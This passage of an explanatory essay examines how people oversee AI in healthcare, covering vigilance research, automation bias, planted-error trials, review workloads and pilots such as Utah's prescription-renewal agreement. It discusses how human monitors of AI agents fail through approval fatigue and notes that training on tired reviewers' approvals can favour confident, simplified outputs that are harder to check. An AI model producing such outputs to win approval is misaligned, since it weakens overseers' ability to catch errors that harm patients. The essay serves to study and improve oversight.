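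Expertise did not significantly change the effect either. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence that trained radiologists and airport screeners are also susceptible. However, two findings suggest the effect may be smaller at work. Smaller studies in the meta-analysis reported larger shifts, which can be a sign of publication bias. The shift was also larger when researchers told participants after every image whether they had been right, and supervisors rarely get such prompt feedback. All of the experiments used visual search, so applying the results to prose and medication lists is an extrapolation.

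Wandering attention may explain many of the misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, breaks and shorter sessions should help, though breaks would help less when a reviewer is paying attention but has learned not to expect a target.

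Remedies have a poor record. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes earlier work that tried seven, including having two people search together and forcing them to respond more slowly. Only one improved detection: inserting short bursts in which targets were common and participants received feedback. It also produced more false alarms, which in a clinic would delay more prescriptions and lead to more phone calls to patients whose renewals were fine.

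### Automation bias

The people in those experiments mostly searched without a machine's advice. Such advice can add another problem, automation bias, which is too much trust in a machine's output. A physician might approve the metformin without opening the chart, or might open it, see the kidney result and approve anyway because the software had recommended it. Software that made her open the chart would prevent only the first mistake. Experiments that planted errors in AI output have measured this bias among physicians.

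Gitau (2026) argues in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* that automation bias is most dangerous when people are short of time, the task is demanding and the system seems authoritative. Gitau's example is reading bone marrow samples for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The diagnosis depends partly on whether abnormal plasma cells make up at least 10% of the marrow, and experts disagree about borderline cells. Hospitals want AI for this task because they have too few specialists, which also means that those who check the AI have little time.

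Gitau presents arguments but no measurements, and recommends, among other things, that clinicians explicitly confirm an AI recommendation before it enters the medical record. That step alone may do little, because, as Bainbridge noted, operators could fill in a log without taking in the numbers.

The order in which a reviewer sees information may matter more. People are more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A clinic could have the physician record her own decision before it shows her the agent's, but then she does nearly all the work the agent was meant to save. More practically, the clinic could do this for a small share of renewals and compare her decisions with those she makes when she sees the recommendation first.

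### Do agents weaken the people who oversee them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply these ideas to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". They argue that an agent produces plans, intermediate steps and messages faster than anyone can read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. People who approve request after request stop paying close attention, which Mitchell et al. call approval fatigue. As the agent takes over more of the work, its users practise less and lose track of what it is doing, so they are least prepared to step in when it matters most.

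Developers often use people's approvals to train or evaluate AI systems, a feedback mechanism that Bainbridge's control rooms did not have. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training can favour confident, simplified summaries, which are even harder to check. A healthcare vendor could have a milder version of this problem without retraining anything if it counted physicians' approvals as evidence of accuracy.

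Mitchell and colleagues respond to three alternative views, one of which is that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, and that agents are improving faster than people can adapt. The distinction holds for prescription renewals, where an approval sends a drug to a patient. But it shows only that agents are harder to supervise than search engines. Finding out whether supervisors adapt would require following the same people over time, and the paper's evidence on agents comes mainly from software developers.

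Another view is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but say that explanations can be wrong or can anchor the reader, and that no interface removes the fatigue of a long session. In healthcare, this view deserves more weight than they give it. The metformin error happens because a blood test is missing from the screen, and displaying the test would help that patient more than giving the reviewer regular breaks.

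The last argument is that oversight will become unnecessary as AI systems become better aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues respond that this relies on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that users' preferences are a poor guide because people like fluent, agreeable outputs. Still, there is a simple case for improving the agent before improving the reviewer. An agent that gets 2% of 400 daily renewals wrong makes eight errors a day, and a reviewer who catches 60% of them misses about three. An agent that gets 0.2% wrong makes fewer than one error a day, even without a reviewer. But somebody has to establish that the rate is 0.2% and notice if it rises.

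### A worked example: 400 renewals a day

That example, with illustrative numbers, shows how much staff time each kind of review needs. An agent handles 400 renewals a day and gets 2%, or eight, of them wrong. A reviewer needs 90 seconds for each renewal and catches 60% of the errors. Her 40% miss rate is similar to what researchers have found when untrained people search for rare targets.

Reading all 400 renewals takes 10 hours, which is longer than one person's working day even without breaks or escalated cases. Supervisory load, the number of outputs one person must check in a given time, limits how much time the clinic can save. If a physician without the agent needed two minutes per renewal, the same work would take 13 hours and 20 minutes, so full review would save only a quarter of the time. A single reviewer working eight hours without breaks would have 72 seconds per renewal.

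She stops about five of the eight errors, so about three a day reach patients. Whether that is worse than before depends on how many errors clinicians would have made on their own. Her task is also monotonous. She reads 20 renewals in half an hour, and two out of three half-hours contain no error.

A second reviewer who independently caught 60% of the three remaining errors would leave a little over one, but the second review would take nearly 10 more hours. Two reviewers who read the same summary are not independent, however. If three of the day's eight errors could be detected only from blood tests that neither reviewer could see, both would miss all three. Giving the first reviewer access to those tests would probably cost less than hiring the second.

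Sampling takes much less time. Reviewing a random 10% of the renewals, or 40, takes one hour. The chance that the sample includes at least one of k errors is 1 − 0.9^k. If the reviewer catches 60% of the errors she sees, the chance that she finds at least one is 1 − 0.94^k.

| Errors among all renewals (k) | Chance the sample includes one | Chance the reviewer finds one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 6% |
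| 3 | 27% | 17% |
| 8 (one day) | 57% | 39% |
| 16 (one day at double the error rate) | 81% | 63% |
| 40 (one five-day week) | 99% | 92% |

With one reviewer-hour a day, the clinic would therefore almost certainly find an error within a week. But on average, the agent would make 16 errors every two days and the reviewer would find only one of them. If she reads the sample after the prescriptions have gone out, all 16 errors will already have reached the pharmacy.

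A reviewer also learns little from one day's errors about whether the agent has become less accurate. Suppose its error rate doubles to 4%. Even if she caught every error in her sample, she would find two or more on 48% of days, compared with 19% before. Over 20 working days, the samples would contain about 32 errors instead of 16, which is a much clearer sign of a change. Someone has to keep that running count, and if a different physician reviews the sample each day, the clinic should decide who.

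The clinic can't assume that its reviewers catch 60% of errors, so it has to measure the rate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors, called canaries. Eight a day would add 12 minutes of reading. After about 100 of them, or two and a half working weeks, the clinic would know its catch rate to within roughly 10 percentage points. It would have to ensure that no planted renewal could reach a pharmacy. Bainbridge warned against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators would stop trusting it. The clinic should therefore tell reviewers about the planted cases and exclude them from the agent's own error count.

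### Laboratory results released by rule

Clinical laboratories have long let software release routine results without staff review. The software applies fixed rules to each result, checking, for example, whether the value is within set limits and plausible given the patient's earlier results. It releases the results that pass and holds the rest for a person to check.

The American laboratory regulations in the eCFR (the government's online code of federal regulations) give no figure for this. Their sections on comparing results, correcting problems and keeping records do not mention automatic release. They require the laboratory to have a system that identifies results inconsistent with the patient's age, sex, diagnosis or other test values, when that information is available. The laboratory must also record who performed each test.

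The most useful part for AI supervision is the rule on control samples, whose correct values the laboratory already knows. For blood gases, the laboratory must test one control sample in every eight hours of testing and include both low and high values each day. If a control fails, the laboratory must evaluate all patient results from that run and since the last acceptable run. The evidence for automatic release comes from each laboratory, which must keep showing that its own equipment gives correct results. The regulation cites no studies in support of the practice.

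A clinic could do something similar with an agent. Every morning, it could submit a metformin renewal request for an invented patient with failing kidneys. If the agent renewed the prescription, the clinic would stop using the agent and recheck every renewal since the last test it passed. This would have exposed the blind spot in the metformin case before it affected any patient.

Invented patients are a weaker check on an AI agent than control samples are on a laboratory test. A control sample goes through much the same chemical process as a patient's sample, so a correct control result is good evidence that the patients' results are correct too. An invented patient tests only one combination of drug, history and wording, and the agent may fail on another. Staff can also read and change the rules in laboratory software one at a time, which they cannot do with a language model.

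### One hundred slides a day

Cytology has the clearest numerical limit. Cytotechnologists look through a microscope for abnormal cells, mostly in Pap tests for cervical cancer, and most slides are normal. In November 1987, the *Wall Street Journal* reported on "Pap mills" that gave screeners an incentive to rush. *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* (Paxton, 2010) describes how the report helped lead to the federal laboratory law of 1988. Before the law, some laboratories paid per case or set quotas of more than 200 slides a day.

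The current federal rule allows a person to examine no more than 100 slides in 24 hours, across all the laboratories where they work. Examining 100 slides must take at least eight hours, an average of 4.8 minutes each, and someone who screens for four hours may examine only 50. The 100-slide limit is an absolute maximum and "must not be employed as an individual's performance target". A supervisor must set each person's limit according to their accuracy and reassess it at least every six months.

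The same regulation also requires a qualified person to review at least 10% of the gynaecological cases that cytotechnologists judged negative, before the laboratory reports those results. The selection must include patients with a higher than average probability of cervical cancer. A purely random sample, like the one in the worked example, does not prioritise the cases where an error is most likely or would do the most harm.

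Ann Moriarty, a cytopathologist whom Paxton interviewed, said the original limits were "just decided upon without any scientific backing". Later studies found that screeners detect less as their volume rises, which supports having a limit but does not show that it should be 100. California set a lower limit of 80, and the Wadsworth Center (2026), New York State's public health laboratory, proposed standards in August that would also limit gynaecological slides to 80. Moriarty credited workload limits, retrospective reviews and attention to abnormal rates for better quality since 1988. Because several changes happened at once, nobody can say how much the limits contributed.

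From 2003 the FDA approved devices that pick out the parts of a slide a person should look at, and it allowed up to 200 slides a day with one device and 170 with another. In a public comment to a federal advisory committee, Roberson (2012) noted that the 100-slide rule predated this technology and asked for more flexibility. Yet Paxton reports that the devices usually raised productivity by only 30–50%, so a limit of 200 could allow a faster pace than the productivity gain justified.

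The regulators count a slide as half a slide toward a screener's allowance if she looks only at the parts the device selected, and as one and a half if she then examines the whole slide. This reflects the extra work, but a screener who suspects a problem and examines the whole slide uses up her allowance three times as fast, which puts pressure on her to approve slides without a full check. A clinic that set quotas for reviewing AI output would create the same pressure.

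Enforcement was also weak. Robert Bredt, who inspected laboratories, estimated that 95–99% of cytotechnologists had their individual limit set at the maximum. He told Paxton he had never seen a laboratory discover on its own that someone was screening too many slides. When inspectors found a case, the laboratory had to rescreen every slide from that day. AI review software could count outputs and minutes automatically, removing the manual arithmetic that Bredt blamed.

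With a limit of 100, the clinic in the worked example would need four reviewers for its 400 renewals. Nothing suggests that 100 is the right number for renewals, and it would be even harder to justify for AI outputs in general, which range from a two-line message to a long insurance appeal. A cytotechnologist also examines the cells themselves, even when a device marks where to look, while a reviewer may see only the agent's account of the patient. Laboratories keep their slides, so someone can re-examine exactly what the screener saw years later, and they can compare some results with a later tissue sample. A patient's record, by contrast, keeps changing after the agent has read it, and many wrong renewals never produce a clear sign of the error.

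### Four anaesthetics at once

American anaesthesiologists often direct several operations at the same time while nurse anaesthetists, anaesthesiologist assistants or trainees stay with the patients. The eCFR text of the Medicare rule says that the programme pays for this "medical direction" only if the physician directs no more than four cases at once. For every patient, she must:

- examine the patient beforehand
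- prescribe the anaesthesia plan
- take part personally in its most demanding stages, including putting the patient to sleep and waking them where applicable
- make sure that a qualified person carries out the rest
- check on the patient at frequent intervals
- stay physically present and available for emergencies
- provide any care needed afterwards.

She must also document this in the patient's record. The limit is a condition of payment and does not forbid covering a fifth case. Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from a company that processes Medicare claims, calls medical direction a billing distinction and says it involves the physician more than the category called medical supervision. According to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, a physician who directs a case receives 50% of the fee for performing it alone. Directing four similar cases at once therefore pays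 her twice as much as performing one alone, which gives her a financial reason to go up to the limit.

The rule gives no evidence for the number four, and the best-known study came more than twenty years after it took effect. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* analysed 578,815 adult patients, matching similar operations that had different staffing. Patients whose anaesthesiologist covered two to three overlapping operations had a 4% higher relative risk of death within 30 days or one of six kinds of major complication than those whose anaesthesiologist covered one to two, and risk rose with greater coverage. The study was observational, so unmeasured differences between patients or hospitals could explain some of the result. The University of Michigan reported that Sachin Kheterpal, one of the researchers, wanted others to replicate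 the findings.

If the finding is right, risk can increase well within a limit that payers have accepted for decades. But a clinic can't use the finding to work out how many AI agents one physician can supervise. Each anaesthetised patient has a trained person beside them who watches continuously and calls for help when something looks wrong. No one watches a renewal agent this way, and the agent may not detect when it needs help. The limit of four also exists partly because two patients can have emergencies at once, whereas most renewals can wait.

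The seven duties are more useful to a clinic than the number. An anaesthesiologist examines the patient and writes the plan before she hands anything over, and she returns for the hardest parts, so she keeps her skills and her knowledge of the case. A physician who reviews an AI agent's prescription renewals may never have met the patient. To get the same protection, a clinic could have the physician decide at the patient's yearly visit which drugs the agent may renew, for how long, and which test results should stop it.

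## Experiments on whether clinicians catch AI errors

Human-factors research predicts that supervisors will miss many of an AI system's errors, especially rare ones. Researchers test this by planting errors in AI output and counting how many of them clinicians correct. In the experiments so far, clinicians have often accepted wrong output, even when they had the training and information to reject it.

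### Wrong advice for trained physicians

Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran one such trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025 and reported it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. The 44 participating physicians had completed 20 hours of training on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. The training covered what the models can do, how to write instructions for them and how to evaluate their answers critically.

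Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes (short written descriptions of patients). They could consult ChatGPT-4o's suggestions for each case or ignore them. Half of the physicians got the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers deliberately put errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, which MedPath reproduces, the errors were subtle and clinically significant, but a trained doctor should have been able to identify them.

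Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group had written them, based on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. Participating physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6).

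These averages understate the effect of a single wrong suggestion, because the second group had sound advice in half of its cases. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the gaps in those cases would be about twice as large, at 28 points in reasoning and 37 in leading diagnoses. NEJM Clinician also reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so its errors could not have misled the rest.

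However, automation bias may not explain the whole gap. In the three altered cases, one group had correct advice and the other had wrong advice, so the gap combines the harm of a bad suggestion with the loss of a good one. A third group without ChatGPT would have separated the two effects. Because there was no such group, we can't tell whether physicians do worse with an AI that is sometimes wrong than with no AI. We also can't tell whether the 20 hours of training helped, since everyone had it, only that a large gap remained afterward.

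Experience seems to offer some protection against following wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

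People may also be poor judges of whether an AI has misled them. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) had 185 second-year medical students rank possible diagnoses for a case before and after using a chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students and worsened for 26. Both groups rated the chatbot's influence higher than did students whose accuracy stayed the same. They seem to have noticed that it changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. Experienced clinicians may be better judges, but a hospital shouldn't rely on asking its supervisors whether the AI has misled them.

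### Warnings about doubtful answers

The Pakistani team then tested behavioral nudges as a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six vignettes and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. This time, the advice given to every participant contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Participants needed at least 10 hours of training on LLMs, according to the DecenTrialz registration page of the same title.

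Half of the physicians also received warnings. The researchers told them how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and showed an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour beside each recommendation. The rating was the average of judgments by three LLMs from different model families. Physicians who received the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

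That is encouraging, but the interval includes effects too small to matter much. The trial can't show which part of the warning helped, because the physicians received both parts together. It also had no group that received error-free advice, so it can't show how much of the harm from the errors the warnings prevented. The 7.6 points are about half the 14-point gap in the earlier trial, but the two trials used different AI models and different physicians.

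Such a warning could ease the workload problem by showing a reviewer where to spend time. Suppose a clinic has 400 renewals a day, eight of them wrong, and other AI models flag 40, including six of the eight errors. A reviewer who spent five minutes on each flagged renewal and 30 seconds on each of the others would need about 6 hours and 20 minutes, compared with 10 hours if she spent 90 seconds on every renewal. But the other two errors would not be flagged, and she would have only 30 seconds to notice each one.

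The method also works best when the models make different mistakes. In the trial, researchers deliberately put errors into one model's recommendations, so the other models had a good chance of disagreeing. In the metformin case, three models that read the same intake summary would all lack the kidney result and might all approve the renewal.

### Wrong drafts in the inbox

In both diagnostic trials, physicians could ignore the AI. Someone who clears an inbox of AI-drafted replies has to do something with every draft, which is closer to a supervisor's job. Biro and colleagues (2025) simulated such an inbox for 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites in the Baltimore–Washington area. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the exercise, in which each physician reviewed 18 drafts, edited them as needed and "sent" them. Four of the drafts contained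 a significant error:

- a typo in a medication name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- advice about a stomach bug for a child with signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed, on average, two-thirds of the four wrong AI drafts. At least 13 missed each error, and only one physician corrected all four. Only five flagged the wrong reply about a child. These rates are imprecise because the sample is small, and 13 misses out of 20 is compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

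Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the drafts containing errors without edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least 20% must have edited the draft and left the error in. A hospital can easily count how often staff edit AI drafts, and it might read a high rate as a sign of careful review. In this simulation, that count would have included physicians who edited the reply but still told the parent of a seriously ill child about stomach viruses.

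Missing information doesn't explain the most dangerous errors. The child's symptoms were textbook signs of ketoacidosis. Giving reviewers full access to the chart would help with the metformin renewal, but it wouldn't solve the problem in the child's case.

Nonetheless, 95% of the physicians found the drafts helpful, 90% trusted them and 75% thought they were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the many correct drafts may have made reviewers less vigilant, which fits the research on rare targets. But the simulation can't show that the drafts caused the misses, because it had no comparison group of physicians who wrote their own replies. Some participants might have mistaken ketoacidosis for a stomach bug even without an AI draft. For a hospital that relies on physician review to make AI drafts safe, however, the cause matters less than the fact that the review usually failed.

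### Google's review screen

In July 2025, researchers at Google published an attempt to design the whole process around the reviewing physician. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, adapted the company's diagnostic chatbot, AMIE, so that it could interview patients but not give them individual medical advice. That ruled out offering a diagnosis, or recommending a treatment, test or lifestyle change for the particular patient. The adapted version is called g-AMIE, for guardrailed AMIE, and it works in four steps:

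1. One AI program takes the patient's history, forms a provisional list of diagnoses and asks questions to distinguish between them. It then summarises what it has learned so that the patient can correct it.
2. Before each reply reaches the patient, another program checks it for medical advice and can revise it up to three times.
3. A third program writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps.
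4. A physician reads the note and the draft on a screen that also shows the full transcript. She can edit them, and then either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

This is approval before release, but the physician can give it whenever she is free after the patient's interview. The transcript lets her check the AI's note against the patient's words, although the AI chose the questions. Ten outpatient physicians helped design the screen.

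To test the process, the researchers chose 60 conditions, only half of which British guidance expects physician assistants to handle independently. A laboratory that prepares clinical examinations wrote a scenario for each condition. Trained patient actors performed every scenario three times by text chat, once with g-AMIE, once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, and once with an early-career primary care physician. The human interviewers also had to withhold medical advice and write a note and a message. Experienced physicians then reviewed all the cases without knowing who had done the interview. Another group of physicians, who had the correct answers, rated the work before and after the reviewers' edits.

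| Result | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Leading diagnosis correct, as scored by an AI grader | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Reviewer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Reviewer's edits did not improve diagnostic quality | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
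| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human interviewers. Physicians usually work out a diagnosis while talking to the patient and share it when they are ready, and none of the participants had practised withholding it. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do.

The reviewers' edits to g-AMIE's work improved diagnostic quality in four of the 60 scenarios (6.7%), reduced it in 13 (21.7%) and left it unchanged in 43 (71.7%). The raters judged the reviewers' final decisions favourably in only half of the g-AMIE cases.

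The reviewers may have been more useful than this result suggests. Many of their edits shortened g-AMIE's long notes, for instance by removing the explanation for choosing one diagnosis over others. A busy colleague might welcome that, but a rater looking for a complete argument might mark the note down. Reviewers and raters may also have pictured different uses for the notes, since nobody was going to treat or bill these patients.

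The reviewers caught mistakes. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely as a result. g-AMIE and the human interviewers invented or misremembered details like this at similar rates. Reviewers consistently corrected these errors in the cases that Vedadi and colleagues examined closely. They also often added urgent tests or a higher level of care. They seem to have been better at checking facts and adding safeguards than at improving the diagnosis.

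Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less physician time than conducting a full consultation by text. If a consultation takes 20 minutes, the review takes 12, and a physician could review five cases an hour instead of seeing three patients. But the consultation times came from an earlier Google study with different physicians. Typing is also slower than talking, so the saving over a spoken visit could be smaller.

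Vedadi and colleagues interviewed seven of the reviewing physicians and concluded that reading and editing the notes took considerable effort. The physicians also took slightly longer to review g-AMIE's cases than the human interviewers' cases, probably because its notes were longer. If a clinic used all the time saved for extra reviews, its physicians would spend the day checking continuously, without the easier moments of an ordinary consultation. The study doesn't show how well they would review cases by the end of such a day.

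### How test cases differ from routine work

An experiment with planted errors measures the share of errors that reviewers miss, but not how often the AI makes them, because the researchers choose how many to plant. The number of errors that reach patients depends on both, so estimating it also requires data on the AI's error rate in real use.

The miss rate may not carry over to routine work either. Qazi's flawed-advice group met an error in half of its vignettes, Dratsch's radiologists in 12 of 50 mammograms and Biro's physicians in four of 18 messages. Errors in routine work are usually much rarer, so reviewers may miss a larger share of them. Reviewers may also be less careful when nobody is studying them. A session of an hour or two is weak evidence of how closely the same people would check in their third month.

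Other differences could make routine work safer than the experiments suggest. A physician may know the patient, and can phone them with a question or ask a colleague. The pharmacist may notice a wrong dose, and the patient may write back to say the advice makes no sense. Most experiments leave out all of these safeguards, so their miss rates apply to one reviewer, not a whole clinic.

A vignette of the metformin case also could not test whether a physician with forty renewals waiting would open the chart to look for the kidney result. The writer of a vignette decides which facts to include, so the reviewer would either see the result at once or have no way to catch the error.

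Patient actors are more realistic than a page of text, but they follow a script. Real patients forget medicines, mention the main symptom last or have three problems at once. An actor also doesn't get sicker after a bad decision, so these studies measure the quality of notes and plans, not injuries.

Researchers have to plant errors that experts agree on and that a competent clinician could find, or the results would be hard to score. Real AI errors include many that reasonable doctors would argue about, as well as omissions that no one can detect from the output alone. Reviewers probably catch fewer of those omissions.

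### Consultations with real patients

Google's researchers and a Boston hospital later tried AMIE with real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, recruited 100 adults who had urgent-care appointments at a primary care clinic. Between April and November 2025, each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the visit. Unlike g-AMIE, this version told patients about possible diagnoses, presenting them as topics to discuss with their clinician.

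One of seven physicians watched each conversation live through a shared screen. The physician had to stop the chat if someone was at risk of harm, the AI caused serious distress, the conversation could cause clinical harm, or the patient asked to end it. Afterwards, the physician spoke with the patient and corrected any errors. A different clinician treated the patient and received the transcript and a summary before the visit.

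The supervising physicians never stopped a conversation, but with 100 patients, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. AMIE may still have made errors, because the supervisors could leave smaller ones to the discussion afterwards. The patients were also a fairly low-risk group, since clinic staff had already ruled out emergencies and the study excluded patients who were pregnant, had mental health complaints or lacked a computer or tablet to type on.

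Each conversation also had its own physician watching, so the clinic used more physician time than it would have without the AI. That is reasonable for a first trial with patients, but it doesn't show how well a physician could supervise ten conversations at once or check transcripts at the end of the day.

Eight weeks later, the researchers took each patient's final diagnosis from the medical record. AMIE had listed it among its possibilities in 90% of cases, and among its top three in 75%. Evaluators who didn't know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans about as highly as the clinicians' for quality and safety, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The clinicians had the advantage of having met the patient and being able to read AMIE's list of diagnoses first. Supervisors would usually have that advantage too, and the result suggests that they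 can contribute knowledge of what will work for a particular patient. The researchers didn't show the clinicians AMIE's plans, so they didn't test whether the clinicians would catch a bad one.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial of another intake chatbot, PreA, in real care. To test whether physicians simply adopted its assessments, the researchers compared notes by physicians who had its help with notes by those who didn't. A classification program told the two sets apart only slightly better than chance. The notes did not differ significantly in history taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment.

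The researchers call this compelling evidence that physicians didn't directly adopt the AI's content. The result is reassuring, but I would expect the same pattern if physicians had barely read the chatbot's report, or had accepted advice that matched what they would have done anyway.

The trial included no deliberately wrong advice either, so it didn't measure how often physicians catch AI errors. It does suggest that physicians may rely on an AI less at work than in a test built around its suggestions.

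### When the AI is usually right

Supervision is different if the AI is better at the task than the person checking it. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts. It also announced the system in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026). MAI-DxO starts without the full case, decides what to ask and which tests to order, and updates its hypotheses as the answers come in (The Express Tribune, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor*, 2026).

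The Korean journalist 박 (2026) reports in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* that Microsoft's diagnostic tool MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them. On cases from emergency admissions, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The study did not compare the AI with specialists or teams, who would normally handle cases as hard as the journal's. It was also a simulation and did not establish any effect on patients' outcomes, as EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out. The AI's lead is still large, and it may grow. The Ukrainian journalist Сизов (2026), in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках*, reports that much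 of the improvement came from stronger underlying models and that Microsoft's coordination added a further gain.

Suppose a general physician reviews 100 of the journal's cases after MAI-DxO has diagnosed them. About 83 diagnoses are right and 17 are wrong. If she overrules 5% of the right ones, she loses about four, so she has to correct at least five of the 17 wrong ones to improve the total. If she replaced the AI's diagnosis every time she disagreed with it, the final accuracy would be her own 36%. She can help only if she is much more likely to overrule a wrong diagnosis than a right one.

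Trials of physicians who work with AI suggest that catching its errors is difficult. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) collects results from recent studies, including three that compared physicians alone, physicians with AI, and AI alone. Goh and colleagues ran two of the three with GPT-4, and McDuff and colleagues ran the other with a Google model.

| Trial | Task | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
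|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Diagnostic reasoning, six vignettes | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Treatment decisions, five vignettes | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Correct diagnosis among the top ten, 302 published cases | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |

Physicians scored higher with AI in all three trials, but never higher than the AI alone. With its help, they closed about a ninth of the gap between their scores and the AI's in the 2024 trial, half in McDuff's trial, and nine-tenths in the 2025 trial. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that neither the two-point gain in 2024 nor the difference in time per case (519 seconds with AI, 565 without) was statistically significant.

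These physicians must often have set aside good advice, which is the opposite of automation bias. The edits that made g-AMIE's diagnoses worse may be another example. A hospital that trains its supervisors only to distrust AI could therefore make its care less accurate. Supervisors need to tell good advice from bad, and the experiments with planted errors suggest that they often can't do this from the output alone.

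How people and AI share the work may also matter. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that physicians in the 2025 trial received information in stages, and cites other work suggesting larger benefits when physicians have AI training or follow a collaborative process. The three trials in the table differ in too many ways to show which of these explains the results.

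All three trials also gave the physician and the AI the same case to read. A reviewer who has no extra information and is less accurate than the AI can't add much by redoing its diagnosis. In a clinic, the physician may have examined the patient, read the full chart or learned that the patient can't afford the drug.

A supervising clinician could look for dangerous outputs and leave finer judgments to the AI. An AI with a high average score can still produce dangerous outputs. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* describes a 2025 evaluation of 31 LLMs on 100 real consultation cases, in which recommendations could have caused severe harm in up to 22.2% of cases. Safety scores were only moderately related to scores on tests of medical knowledge. Newer models may be safer, but a hospital would have to measure their safety separately from their diagnostic accuracy.

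A reviewer who looks only for dangerous errors might catch more of them than one who checks everything. No trial described here has tested this, and the blood clot and the child with ketoacidosis in Biro's simulation were dangers of exactly this kind. Before relying on this division of work, a hospital should plant similar errors among its own drafts and count how many its reviewers stop.

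## Deployed clinical systems and the people who check them

A hospital or regulator that wants to reduce its checks on a deployed AI system doesn't know where the errors are, unlike researchers who plant errors in AI output. It has to judge from other signs, such as how often reviewers agree with the system, what patients and pharmacists complain about, and which illnesses later appear in people the system had cleared. Utah's prescription pilots rely mainly on how often reviewers agree with the system. Researchers in a Swedish mammography trial counted the cancers that appeared in the two years after screening, which gives much stronger evidence for reducing checks.

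### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed their agreement in October 2025, and the pilot opened in January 2026. In the first of its three phases, physicians approve each prescription renewal before release. In the second, they review every renewal afterward, and in the third, review covers only a monthly sample. During the first two phases, physicians assess whether each renewal was appropriate, whether the medication history was accurate, and how well the software screened for drug interactions, questioned the patient and reasoned about the answers.

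The agreement lists benchmarks for each phase. Phase one measures the share of requests the software approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how many prescriptions reach the pharmacy without a technical fault. Phase two adds the rates at which patients and pharmacists ask for a physician. Phase three adds patient satisfaction and speed. The agreement sets no pass mark for any of these. Several measure convenience, and the approval rate would go up if the software became less careful.

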